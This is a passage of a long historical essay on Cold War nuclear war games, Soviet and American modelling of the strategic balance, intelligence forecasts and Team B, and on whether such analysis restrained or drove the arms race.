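Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final decisions for the American side but used stand-ins to hide their role. Weinberger worried that players would behave differently if they knew, and that a leak would alarm the Soviets, who were already watching NATO's exercises for signs of a real attack.

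In War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the game. The Soviet team attacked West Germany, first with a biological weapon and later with conventional forces and chemical weapons. When its troops began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviets replied in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, and later against military bases, with explosions that also hit cities. They explained themselves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered an all-out attack, and half a billion people died in the game.

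This account comes mainly from Bracken, who kept a record of the game; Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger; and a newspaper article. The Pentagon has released its own report, but heavy redactions remove the findings and their real-world implications. According to an unredacted passage, signals that seem clear to one side are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game".

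Bracken says Weinberger and Vessey were so disturbed that they threw out several strategies, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. This is plausible, but public documents do not confirm it. NATO's formal strategy, which allowed first use of nuclear weapons, stayed in force until after the Cold War. If the game changed American thinking, the change was probably in private plans and in what Weinberger would have advised in a crisis.

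The American side in Proud Prophet followed NATO doctrine and a modified version of the real nuclear war plan, while the Soviet team used Soviet plans as American experts understood them. The game was meant to find out what would happen if people carried out these plans. Its result is therefore better evidence that the plans were dangerous than that Weinberger would have followed them in a real war, and it conflicts less with the restraint that Pauly found than it seems to.

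### What 580 players did with a secret advantage

Most of these games ran only once or twice, so nobody can tell which feature of a game produced its result. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) dealt with this by running the same game with 115 teams and 580 players. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

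The researchers varied only what the teams knew about cyber weapons. Some teams learned that they had secret access to the neighbour's nuclear command system, which would probably stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had the same access to theirs. Others had both the access and the vulnerability, and others had neither.

Many theorists would expect the teams with only the weakness to be the most dangerous, because they might fire before losing the ability to do so. None of them used nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, a fairly mild crisis, nobody else did either. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear attack:

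| What the team had | Share that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Weakness only | 0% |
| Weapon and weakness | 11% |
| Weapon only | 21% |

If the groups were about the same size, these percentages represent about nine teams. The chance that all nine would be in the half with the cyber weapon by luck is about 1 in 500. The difference between 11 and 21 percent is much less certain because it amounts to about three teams.

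Players with the weakness often said it made them more careful, because they were not sure their own weapons would work. Players with the cyber weapon tended to trust it, although the researchers had described the uncertainties of both in almost the same words. More than 80 percent of teams that had the weapon used it in the second scenario, many as part of a plan to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. About 30 percent of teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway.

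But the weakness also led some teams to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the decision to launch. This made it harder for the neighbour to disarm them but raised the risk of a war starting by accident.

The experiment has weaknesses that older games did not. The teams played for only about three hours against an opponent that existed only on paper, and they made their next decisions without learning the consequences of their first. The players ranged from students to nuclear experts. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react to an apparent advantage than of how often a real cabinet would use nuclear weapons.

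The game's results are still relevant to Cold War counterforce. Schelling and Ellsberg worried mainly that a government would attack because it feared losing its weapons. In this game, the teams that believed they could disarm the enemy were more dangerous.

The format of a study can also affect its results. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey with an experimental war game called SIGNAL. In the survey, having nuclear weapons with smaller or more specialised effects seemed to make escalation more likely, but the effect was weaker in the game. In both, people used the smaller weapons in place of larger ones.

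### Scenarios that leave out the decision

Nuclear weapons are used much more often in scenarios than in real life. Michaels (2024) argues in *Politically unthinkable?* that this is because scenarios usually begin after a leader has decided to use them. The planner then chooses targets and weapons without explaining what political goal could have made the decision seem worthwhile.

He gives three reasons why a leader might refuse to use nuclear weapons. Using them could bring nuclear retaliation or encourage other countries to use them too. It could cost the country its allies and reputation. It could also be an unsuitable way to get what the leader wants, since most political disputes have nothing to do with destroying a target.

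Michaels applies this to the Soviet first strike, which featured in many American arguments about missiles. Critics such as Rathjens usually challenged the scenario's technical details, such as how many Minutemen would survive. Michaels thinks they should also have asked what dispute could have led Soviet leaders to take such a risk. An analyst who leaves out that question can show that an attack is possible and use that to justify new weapons, even if no Soviet leader would want to launch one.

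Michaels finds the same problem outside the Cold War. In 2015 Khalid Kidwai, a retired Pakistani general, justified short-range nuclear weapons by describing a possible Indian attack with eight or nine armoured brigades. Michaels replies that Pakistan has a large army that could fight such a force, and that India would already hesitate to invade a hostile country of 240 million people.

Some scenarios deliberately leave out politics. A war game about Taiwan by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and MIT, which The Republic of Agora (2024) reproduces, cast players as military commanders and minimised political factors. Its designers said they were not studying how likely nuclear use was. This is a reasonable way to study the military effects, as long as nobody cites the results as a forecast.

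The strongest objection to Michaels is that leaders may have avoided nuclear war partly because of the forces these scenarios helped to justify. Decades without nuclear use therefore cannot show that the forces were unnecessary. Nuclear war was also not always a remote possibility. Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the chance of nuclear war over Cuba had been "somewhere between one in three, and even". A scenario based on Cuba would already contain much of the politics Michaels wants. But his criticism applies well to the surprise attack out of nowhere, the case American planners used most often to test how many missiles they needed.

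### Did a game ever change a weapons programme?

There is no clear case of an American political-military game leading the government to cancel, shrink or delay a nuclear weapons programme. The public record is incomplete, and a game could have influenced an official who never mentioned it. But between 1960 and 1972, while players in game after game declined to use nuclear weapons, the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled. In November 1983, a few months after Proud Prophet, the United States began deploying new Pershing II nuclear missiles in West Germany.

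Refusing to use weapons in a crisis is different from refusing to buy them. A player deciding whether to fire has to consider the immediate consequences, while an official deciding whether to buy a missile can tell himself that it will prevent a war and never be used. Cautious players can even create demand for new weapons. If they will not use large nuclear weapons to defend Berlin, they can buy more tanks, or smaller nuclear weapons that an enemy might believe they would use. In the social scientists' game at RAND, nobody fired a nuclear weapon, but the players still produced an analysis of how the United States might share such weapons with its European allies.

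Advocates can use games in the same way today. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Keay and Peters (2026) cite an exercise called Azure Dragon, in which a conventional war over Taiwan could turn into a limited nuclear one. They conclude that the United States needs stronger regional nuclear forces to deter China. Someone else could use the same result to argue for negotiating limits on those forces or keeping them out of the region. The exercise may show that the danger is real, but the choice between these responses depends on how China would react to an American buildup. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs disagreed over the same kind of question in Austin.

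The fictional war game in the 1983 film *WarGames* has a better documented effect on policy than most real ones. Schneider and colleagues recount that Reagan ordered a review of computer security after seeing the film, in which a teenager accidentally breaks into the American nuclear command system. The review led to a 1984 presidential directive on protecting government computers and communications.

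## How did Soviet leaders measure the balance, and what did they conclude?

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982, was as shaken by calculations of nuclear war as Eisenhower and Kennedy had been. At an exercise in 1972, Soviet officers showed him the results of a simulated American first strike that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. They then gave him a button and asked him to order retaliation. His hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

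The story comes from General Andrian Danilevich, who was there. An American analyst interviewed him and other retired Soviet officers, weapons designers and officials for a Pentagon-sponsored study by the contractor BDM and for the thesis *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995). Danilevich recalled that nobody circulated the results of the 1972 study. Later models assumed that more of the attacking warheads would miss or fail to explode, which made the destruction look more bearable. The Soviet modellers did this to protect morale, whereas American planners often chose assumptions that made their own position look worse.

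### The correlation of forces

Soviet officials judged their position by the "correlation of forces". In its broad sense, the term covered economic, political and social strength as well as weapons, and according to Communist theory the correlation was shifting in socialism's favour. Military planners used the term more narrowly, for the forces that would meet in a particular war or campaign.

Danilevich did not think the ratio of forces could predict the result of a war, because in practice a side with a 3-to-1 advantage could still lose. If the ratio could predict the result, he said, a country with twice its enemy's forces could simply ask the enemy to surrender.

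For nuclear weapons, Soviet analysts combined the number of warheads, their explosive power and their accuracy. Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party official for the defence industry, told Hines that by the early 1980s better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal. Better accuracy alone could produce such an increase under a common Western formula, which measures the threat to a hardened target as explosive power raised to the two-thirds, divided by the square of the typical miss distance. With the same number of missiles, cutting the miss distance by 42 percent triples the result.

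The Soviets concluded that equality could not last, because either side might suddenly pull ahead. According to Hines, they thought the balance would be stable only if one side was clearly superior, and that they would be secure only if they were that side. They wanted superiority mainly for safety, since informed officers did not think anyone could win a nuclear war in a meaningful sense. But a government that believes it needs superiority to be safe will compete even if it would prefer peace. Hines thinks the Soviet Union would probably have kept building even if the United States had slowed down.

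### Who did the calculations?

The General Staff planned how to fight a war, and its operations directorate had the most authority over strategy. It used modelling by a military intelligence institute. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the ICBMs, had their own institute, and the ministry that built the missiles had another, TsNIIMash. The design bureaus that developed the weapons had their own experts and often controlled the technical information. Civilian institutes became more important later. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled a war in Europe for military intelligence, moved to one of them, an institute for systems studies, in 1977.

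Rival institutes could therefore give Soviet leaders competing analyses of the same weapon. Hines found that the quality of the analysis seemed to have little effect on who won. Both the officers and the industrialists he interviewed said the military often lost.

The evidence for this account is much thinner than the evidence on American decisions. Hines tried repeatedly to get into the Defence Ministry and Communist Party archives, but documents from after 1963 were almost inaccessible. He relied on people's memories, some of which were wrong or at least doubtful. Kataev, for example, insisted that the Americans had begun the MX missile in the mid-1960s, about a decade before they did. Hines asked people from different organisations the same questions and compared their answers, but this cannot replace the original calculations. Milne notes that Western scholars tried in the 1980s to reconstruct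 Soviet models, with limited success.

### What leaders did with unwelcome results

In June 1968, TsNIIMash presented calculations showing that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war whether it struck first or retaliated. Grechko, who was at the meeting, still favoured large numbers of missiles and the option of striking before an American attack arrived. He cancelled a programme for mobile ICBMs that year.

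Tsygichko's team had a similar experience in the early 1970s. It modelled a war in Europe and found that using just 2 percent of available nuclear weapons would stop all operations for two days while the surviving commanders regrouped. The General Staff accepted the findings and sent them to the Party's Central Committee, which rejected them and ordered the modernisation of nuclear weapons for Europe to continue. This is a clear case of analysis failing to restrain a buildup, because leaders received it before they decided and it gave them a good reason to reconsider.

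The work did influence strategy. Pessimism about nuclear weapons encouraged the General Staff to plan for a long conventional war in Europe, and by the early 1980s it thought an entire war might stay conventional. But the new plan called for a very fast advance into West Germany, so Soviet reluctance to use nuclear weapons gave NATO another reason to fear an invasion.

Some analysis also changed what the Soviet Union bought. In 1966 officials argued over whether to strengthen missile silos. A deputy defence minister said the same money would buy 72 more launchers. Iurii Mozzhorin, the head of TsNIIMash, asked why not build them out of wood and have even more. With Brezhnev's support, the Soviets decided to develop stronger silos.

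In July 1969 the Defence Council, the top leaders' committee on military policy, had to choose between two new ICBMs. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the real question was strategy, and that the country needed missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. The council accepted his argument in principle but decided to build both missiles.

Hines thinks the defence industry largely explains decisions like this. Under Brezhnev, the country at one point had 12 ICBM programmes in development, and factories kept making obsolete weapons because stopping would disrupt production. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, industry leaders objected that people would lose their jobs (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

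Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the BDM study, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence over the size of the force. Soviet officers had an obvious reason to blame the industrialists, although Hines's industrial sources gave a similar account. Industrial influence also explains the number of weapons better than their design, since Hines found that the Soviets often copied American technology, including MIRVs.

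### Reading intentions from silos and exercises

Almost all the Soviet officials Hines interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Some of their evidence came from tests in the mid-1960s, when Soviet engineers set off conventional explosives near full-scale silos to imitate nuclear explosions at ground level. They found that an explosion within a kilometre was very likely to disable a silo, and that one warhead could usually disable two silos less than two kilometres apart.

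Satellite photographs showed American silos that seemed lightly covered and close together. The General Staff concluded that the missiles could not survive an attack and that the Americans must therefore intend to fire them first. The inference was weak because the Minuteman silos were at least 3.5 miles apart, almost three times the distance that worried the Soviet engineers. American analysts had likewise read too much into Soviet missile tests during the missile gap.

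The Soviets were also pessimistic about their own ability to retaliate. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a missile-testing specialist, calculated that after a full-scale American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles, mainly because its communications were vulnerable. The rocket forces' institute estimated 10 percent. The Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBMs in 1980, so it could have launched 28 missiles by the first estimate or 140 by the second, carrying roughly 100 or 500 warheads. Even 100 warheads would have been a catastrophe for the United States, but a Soviet planner who expected to lose the use of 98 percent of his missiles had a strong reason to fire early.

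This fear led to a system called Dead Hand. Once leaders activated it in a crisis, sensors would detect nuclear explosions and trigger the launch of missiles that would transmit firing orders to the ICBMs. Two of Hines's sources said the Soviets deployed it, while two others said the Soviets rejected or abandoned the automatic trigger as too dangerous.

Soviet planners believed that a war in Europe would quickly become nuclear because this regularly happened in NATO exercises (Blackwell, 2020). That study, *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, examined more than 200 American and Soviet land exercises that involved nuclear weapons. Soviet planners wrote that they had studied REFORGER, a series of exercises in which American troops deployed to West Germany, for data and formulas on the correlation of forces. In the 1960s, American intelligence saw Soviet-led exercises go nuclear at the same point as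 NATO's, usually within two days of the start of fighting.

NATO's exercises were a poor sample from which to predict a war. NATO's nuclear units needed practice, and an exercise that ended in a ceasefire would not have given them any. Hines, a former US Army officer in Germany, recalls that exercises routinely assumed the Soviets would reach the Rhine within days, leaving NATO to choose between nuclear weapons and defeat. The exercises showed what NATO would do after a rapid collapse, but Soviet planners seem to have treated them as evidence of how a typical war would unfold.

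Each side also thought the other could act faster. According to Blackwell, the Soviets believed that American forces in Europe could fire nuclear weapons within minutes. The Americans concluded from their own exercises that the Soviets would get the first shot.

Blackwell thinks Soviet exercises revealed an intention to strike first, although in the exercise scripts NATO was always about to strike first. Hines accepts the scripts as evidence that the Soviets planned to attack only if they saw NATO preparing to fire. In a real crisis, the difference between these two intentions would have depended on whether Soviet intelligence could recognise such preparations.

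### The KGB's computer and Operation RYaN

The KGB tried to reduce the correlation of forces to a single number. The most detailed public account is a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. The report, which the US government released in 2015 with many passages blacked out, describes a computer model from the late 1970s with about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The data covered the military, economic and political factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War.

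The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and preferred 70. A score below 40 would mean dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45, and the KGB was sending the results to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, every month.

The score depended heavily on how the programmers weighted the data. Suppose the Soviet Union had 90 percent of American military strength and 30 percent of American economic strength. If both count equally, the score is 60 and the country is safe. If the economy counts for three-quarters, the score falls to 45, which gives the Politburo a reason to worry even though neither country's strength has changed.

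The choice of factors was also odd. Economic strength matters greatly in a war that lasts years, but a country can deter a nuclear attack with a much smaller economy than its rival's if enough of its weapons survive. The Soviet Union had thousands of strategic warheads and was adding more. The model probably measured a real Soviet decline, but that decline did not make an American attack likely.

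The board's report repeats a claim that the Soviets would attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. This is hard to believe. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Brezhnev renounced preemptive attack in 1980, and nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that the Politburo would have let a computer score decide whether to attack. The model may still have made Soviet leaders more fearful.

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced Operation RYaN (an acronym of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing to attack. The model, by contrast, tracked whether the United States was strong enough to be tempted to attack.

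Much of what is known about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for the British. Moscow told his office to look for lights on late at the Ministry of Defence and for changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

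A long list of warning signs will produce false alarms even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose there are 300 signs, and each has a 2 percent chance of looking unusual in a normal month. Headquarters should expect six alarms a month, and the chance of a month with none is about 1 in 400.

Repetition makes this worse because an analyst may not be able to tell whether reports are independent, particularly if officers hide how little they know. Suppose she puts the chance that an attack is being prepared at 1 in 1,000, and each report is twice as likely when one is being prepared as when none is. Five independent reports should raise her estimate to about 3 percent. If all five officers relied on the same newspaper article, their reports should raise it only to 0.2 percent.

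Soviet leaders had good reason to prefer too many warnings to too few. Stalin had ignored signs of the German invasion in June 1941, and Hines found that the memory influenced Soviet planning throughout the Cold War. But officers who had to send Moscow a report every few weeks could not easily say that they had found nothing.

### How close did Able Archer come to war?

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The November 1983 exercise came at a tense time, because the Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner in September and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany.

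During the exercise, the Soviets put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The advisory board considered the danger serious and wrote that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It credited Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence officer, with a lucky decision not to raise the alert level of American forces in response.

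American intelligence had concluded otherwise in May 1984, judging that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent and that much of their alarm was propaganda. The historian Simon Miles argues that the Soviets knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYaN was barely working at the time. Danilevich remembered 1983 as tense but denied that anyone in the General Staff expected an immediate attack. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, quotes another interviewee, apparently General Gelii Batenin, as saying that war was never imminent between 1970 and 1987. He added that each side had misread the other so badly that accidental strikes became more likely.

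Retired generals may not want to admit that they panicked, and American intelligence in 1984 lacked some of the information that the board had in 1990. Still, the public evidence of the alert concerns only parts of the air force, and there is no good evidence that the Politburo considered attacking, so war was probably not close. The greater danger was that an organisation already searching for warning signs would have taken an American response to the Soviet alert for one of them.

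### Scientists against missile defence

Soviet scientists had some success arguing for restraint on missile defence. In July 1967, a month after Kosygin rejected McNamara's argument at Glassboro, the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the leadership supporting an agreement to limit such systems. He thought an attacker could overwhelm or fool any defence for less than the defence cost to build. The leadership would not let him publish his views.

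Keldysh was in a better position to persuade Brezhnev, who relied heavily on his advice about strategic weapons. Burr and Savranskaya report that Keldysh opposed large investments in missile defence and supported arms control. Five years after Glassboro, the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. The decision was consistent with his advice, but the high cost and poor prospects of a nationwide defence would have been good reasons to sign even without it.

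In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences against missiles, including weapons in space. A committee of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov concluded that the Soviet Union did not need to copy SDI, because decoys, extra warheads and weapons aimed at the American satellites would defeat it for a small fraction of its cost. This was McNamara's cost-exchange argument again, and it still allowed for more offensive weapons.

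The Soviet defence industry used SDI to argue for funding for its own space weapons, and it got some of that funding. In May 1987 the Soviets launched Polyus, a huge prototype for a laser battle station, but it failed to reach orbit. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become leader in 1985, did not try to match the whole American programme, however. In February 1987 he also dropped his demand for limits on SDI as a condition for removing medium-range missiles from Europe.

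The scientists' analysis probably helped, because it gave Gorbachev a technical reason to worry less about SDI and came from people outside the institutions that wanted to build a Soviet version. He also had a failing economy and wanted better relations with the West. In December 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating the SS-20, the medium-range missile that Hines calls the key to the General Staff's strategy for winning a conventional war in Europe.

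## Did analysis drive the arms race, or justify decisions already made?

Gorbachev did not try to match all of SDI, although the action-reaction model suggests that he would have. According to this model, each side's weapons decisions drive the other's. McNamara gave its best-known statement in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that a nuclear buildup, or even a realistic chance of one, will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" whatever either government intends. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reprints the passage.

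In the same *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara said that security depends on preparing for "a worst plausible case". He thought the United States had done this in 1961, when the Soviets had very few ICBMs but could have built many more. American officials did not know whether the Soviets would, so they ordered large Minuteman and Polaris forces. McNamara said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, but he defended the decision as necessary at the time.

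This explanation is too generous to McNamara. He kept asking for hundreds more Minutemen after satellites had shown how few ICBMs the Soviets had. In December 1962 he told Kennedy privately that he would take the requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". Doubling the requirement would make the force too large even with good intelligence. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he later gave a tidier account, in which officials worked out how they might use nuclear weapons, then how many they needed, and then compared that number with what they had.

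He also had a reason to stress the model in 1967. In the speech he announced a $5 billion missile defence against China, after resisting missile defence for years. Yet nearly three-quarters of the speech was about the Soviet Union, according to *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967). If a big American defence would provoke more Soviet missiles, the United States had good reason to build only a small one.

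### When does a reaction become a spiral?

Between the world wars, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations for an arms race. If *x* is one country's military spending and *y* is its rival's, the first country's spending changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly a country reacts to its rival, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own forces holds it back, and *g* is the hostility it would feel even if its rival had no weapons. The rival has an equation of the same kind. If both countries have the same *k*, *a* and *g*, each country's spending settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*) when *a* is larger than *k*, and otherwise grows without limit.

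Suppose *g* is $3 billion and *a* is 0.4. Spending settles at $10 billion if *k* is 0.1 and at $30 billion if *k* is 0.3, but it never settles if *k* is 0.4 or more. Two countries can therefore react to each other for decades without their spending spiraling.

By the early 1970s many critics of American weapons programmes were describing a spiral in which American officials habitually overestimated Soviet forces, bought weapons to match the estimate, and so gave the Soviets a reason to build more. Wohlstetter set out to check this claim against the figures.

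### Fifty-one forecasts

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter compared 51 American forecasts with what the Soviets had deployed by 1972. He took the forecasts from the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress rather than from intelligence estimates, because the secretary gave precise numbers and used them to defend his programmes. He left out short-term forecasts that mostly counted launchers already under construction.

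| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the range too high | Top of the range too high | Average middle of the range, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

These totals make the forecasts look better than they were, because they include missiles that the Americans could already see. For ICBMs that the Soviets had not yet started building, the midpoint of the forecast range was on average only a third of the actual number.

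The forecasts also failed to improve. In February 1962 Defense Secretary McNamara predicted that the Soviets would have 350 to 650 ICBMs by mid-1967, and they had about 570. Later forecasts drew on much better satellite photographs but were usually too low. Wohlstetter blamed the belief that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. McNamara said in April 1965 that there was no sign the Soviets were seeking a force as large as America's. The New Republic wrote during the same period that the Russians "seem to have dropped right out of the arms race".

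The result is less overwhelming than it looks, because the 51 forecasts were not independent. They covered four kinds of weapon, and an official who misjudged Soviet plans one year would probably repeat the mistake the next. If there were only one error for each kind of weapon, equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would be too low one time in 16. Some of the errors also arose because the Soviets kept old bombers longer than expected, which was not a new threat. But Wohlstetter still showed that American officials had not always overestimated the Soviets.

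### Spending fell while the Soviets caught up

The second article, Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"*, examined American spending. In 1974 dollars, the budget for strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion in the peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974, a decline of about 8 percent a year after 1961. The area that American strategic weapons could destroy also fell by almost half between 1960 and 1972, because the newer warheads were much smaller.

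He thought people missed the decline because they argued about new weapons and paid little attention to the ones being scrapped. The Air Force had nearly 1,500 B-47s in 1956 and later retired them all. The number of interceptor aircraft and other air defence vehicles fell from more than 8,000 in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972.

The starting date helps his case, since the series begins after the steep rise in spending that followed the Korean War. Spending also falls once a country has bought its missiles and only has to maintain them. He found that the number of offensive strategic warheads had risen by only about half since 1958–60, whereas Norris and Cochran's figures show it growing two and a half times between 1960 and 1972.

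Even so, a budget that fell by nearly two-thirds is hard to reconcile with an American spending spiral and fits better with a slow Soviet reaction. Soviet ICBM numbers rose fastest from about 1966, several years after Kennedy's buildup began. If new missiles took about five years to plan and build, Soviet forces would have been growing just as American spending was falling.

Wohlstetter also argued that overestimating a threat does not always lead to a buildup. McNamara opposed spending on a large missile defence because he expected the Soviets to overwhelm it. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on air defence, partly because planners thought it would not face ICBMs until the late 1960s. A more accurate forecast would have made the programme look futile.

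Cost also limits a spiral. A 1958 study warned that the Soviets might need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then need half a million to destroy the Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter pointed out that half a million missiles would have cost more than the whole American economy produced in a year. The restraining effect of cost, *a* in Richardson's equation, would have stopped the spiral long before the West built that many.

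### Were the important forecasts too high?

Halperin and Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, replied to Wohlstetter's first article in the same issue that carried his second. They said nobody seriously believed that the United States always overestimated the Soviets. In their view, American officials were slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a new weapon, then too quick to assume that they could mass-produce it, and then surprised by how long production went on. Wohlstetter had tested only the last of these claims.

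They gave examples of forecasts about other weapons:

| American forecast | What had happened by 1974 | What the forecast helped to justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1967: plan for Soviet missile defences around major cities by the early 1970s | Only Moscow had one | American MIRVs |
| 1970: Soviet MIRVs possible by mid-1971 | The Soviets were still testing them | Safeguard |
| 1967: a significant Chinese ICBM force possible by the mid-1970s | Officials now expected 20 to 30 missiles by 1980 | The missile defence against China |

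Halperin and Stone chose their examples to make a point, just as they accused Wohlstetter of doing, but the examples suggest that the effect of an error depends on the weapon. Officials underestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, which the United States decided not to match. They overestimated Soviet MIRVs and missile defences, which they used as reasons to buy new American weapons. This pattern is a serious problem for Wohlstetter's argument because averaging all the forecasts would hide it.

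Halperin and Stone also said that secret estimates differed from the threat that politicians debated. A secretary could win support for a large programme by releasing the most alarming parts of a moderate estimate.

Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official and arms negotiator, agreed that some forecasts of Soviet missile defences had been far too high. He recalled a forecast of about 2,000 long-range and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range interceptors, when the Soviets had deployed fewer than 100. But he thought Moscow had given up the larger system because American MIRVs would have defeated it. If he was right, the forecast was wrong partly because the United States acted on it. However, Soviet scientists had their own doubts about missile defence, and the short-range part of the forecast may never have matched a real Soviet plan.

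The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", defended high estimates as insurance. By his count, about 30 percent of intelligence officers still feared a gap in October 1960, so he accused Eisenhower of taking a 30 percent chance of national destruction. But the share of officers who believed there was a gap is not the probability that there was one, and the Soviets could have had the missiles without using them. If there was a 30 percent chance of a gap and a 5 percent chance that the Soviets would exploit it by attacking, the risk was 1.5 percent, which is still very high for a nuclear war but a twentieth of Alsop's figure.

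### Team B

Wohlstetter had warned against swinging from underestimating the Soviets to overestimating them, but his articles strengthened critics who thought the CIA was too optimistic. In 1975 the president's board of intelligence advisers proposed that outsiders analyse the same secret evidence as the agencies. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

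Three outside panels covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the third, which included Nitze and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The organisers deliberately chose people with a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the agencies had, and did not set up a panel of people who thought the agencies were too alarmed. The exercise could therefore show whether a more pessimistic reading was possible, but not whether it was the most likely one.

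In its December 1976 report, Team B said the agencies had counted weapons carefully but had assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. In its view, Moscow did not accept mutual deterrence as permanent and was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B was partly right. American analysts had projected their own ideas onto the Soviets before, including in the forecasts that Wohlstetter tested. The retired Soviet officers Hines interviewed confirmed that the Soviets had wanted superiority, but not that they had believed anyone could win a nuclear war.

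Its claims about weapons held up much worse. It suggested that the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It also found no evidence of a new way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system in secret. The Air Force had reasoned the same way in 1960 about missile sites it could not find.

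The panel on missile accuracy argued that Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than the CIA thought, which made the Minutemen look more vulnerable. In 1985 the CIA concluded that it had overrated the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles with MIRVs. A CIA review in 1989 found that every major estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. Garthoff, reviewing the declassified records, judged that Team B's specific corrections were wrong and always made the threat look larger.

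### How one correction causes the next mistake

The missile gap also began with an overcorrection. Wohlstetter noted that American intelligence had predicted too late a date for the first Soviet ICBM test. After Sputnik exposed this error publicly, the agencies forecast far too many Soviet missiles, culminating in estimates such as NIE 11-8-59. Officials then forecast too few once satellites revealed that mistake. Critics noticed the low forecasts in the early 1970s, and estimates over the following decade were too high again.

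One reason may be that people remember the direction of a mistake better than its cause. Suppose an analyst learns that past forecasts averaged 67 percent of the actual number, and multiplies her new forecasts by 1.5. This works if the Soviets are still building faster than she expects. If they have slowed down and her original method is now accurate, her forecasts will be 50 percent too high. She needs to know why the old forecasts were wrong, and the answer may depend on Soviet decisions that she cannot see.

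Team B did not cause the American buildup of the 1980s by itself. Some of its members campaigned for higher military spending and later worked for Reagan. But spending had begun to rise under President Carter, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 probably did more to win public support for the increase.

### Who was racing whom?

In 1974 the political scientist Graham Allison asked "who's racing whom?" in an essay on the arms race. He argued that weapons resulted from years of work and bargaining among armed services, laboratories, budget offices and politicians, rather than from each government acting as a single decision-maker and responding to its rival's moves. On this view, a new Soviet missile mattered partly because it gave one group of Americans a better argument against another.

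*Service rivalry* is the best-known explanation of this kind. Les Aspin, a congressman and frequent critic of the Pentagon, said in 1974 that its real competition was between the Army and the Navy. Such rivalry helps explain why the United States built bombers, ICBMs and submarine missiles that could all destroy the same cities, but not why the Air Force had to settle for 1,000 Minutemen. Wohlstetter replied to Aspin that other government offices compete to cut military spending and may succeed.

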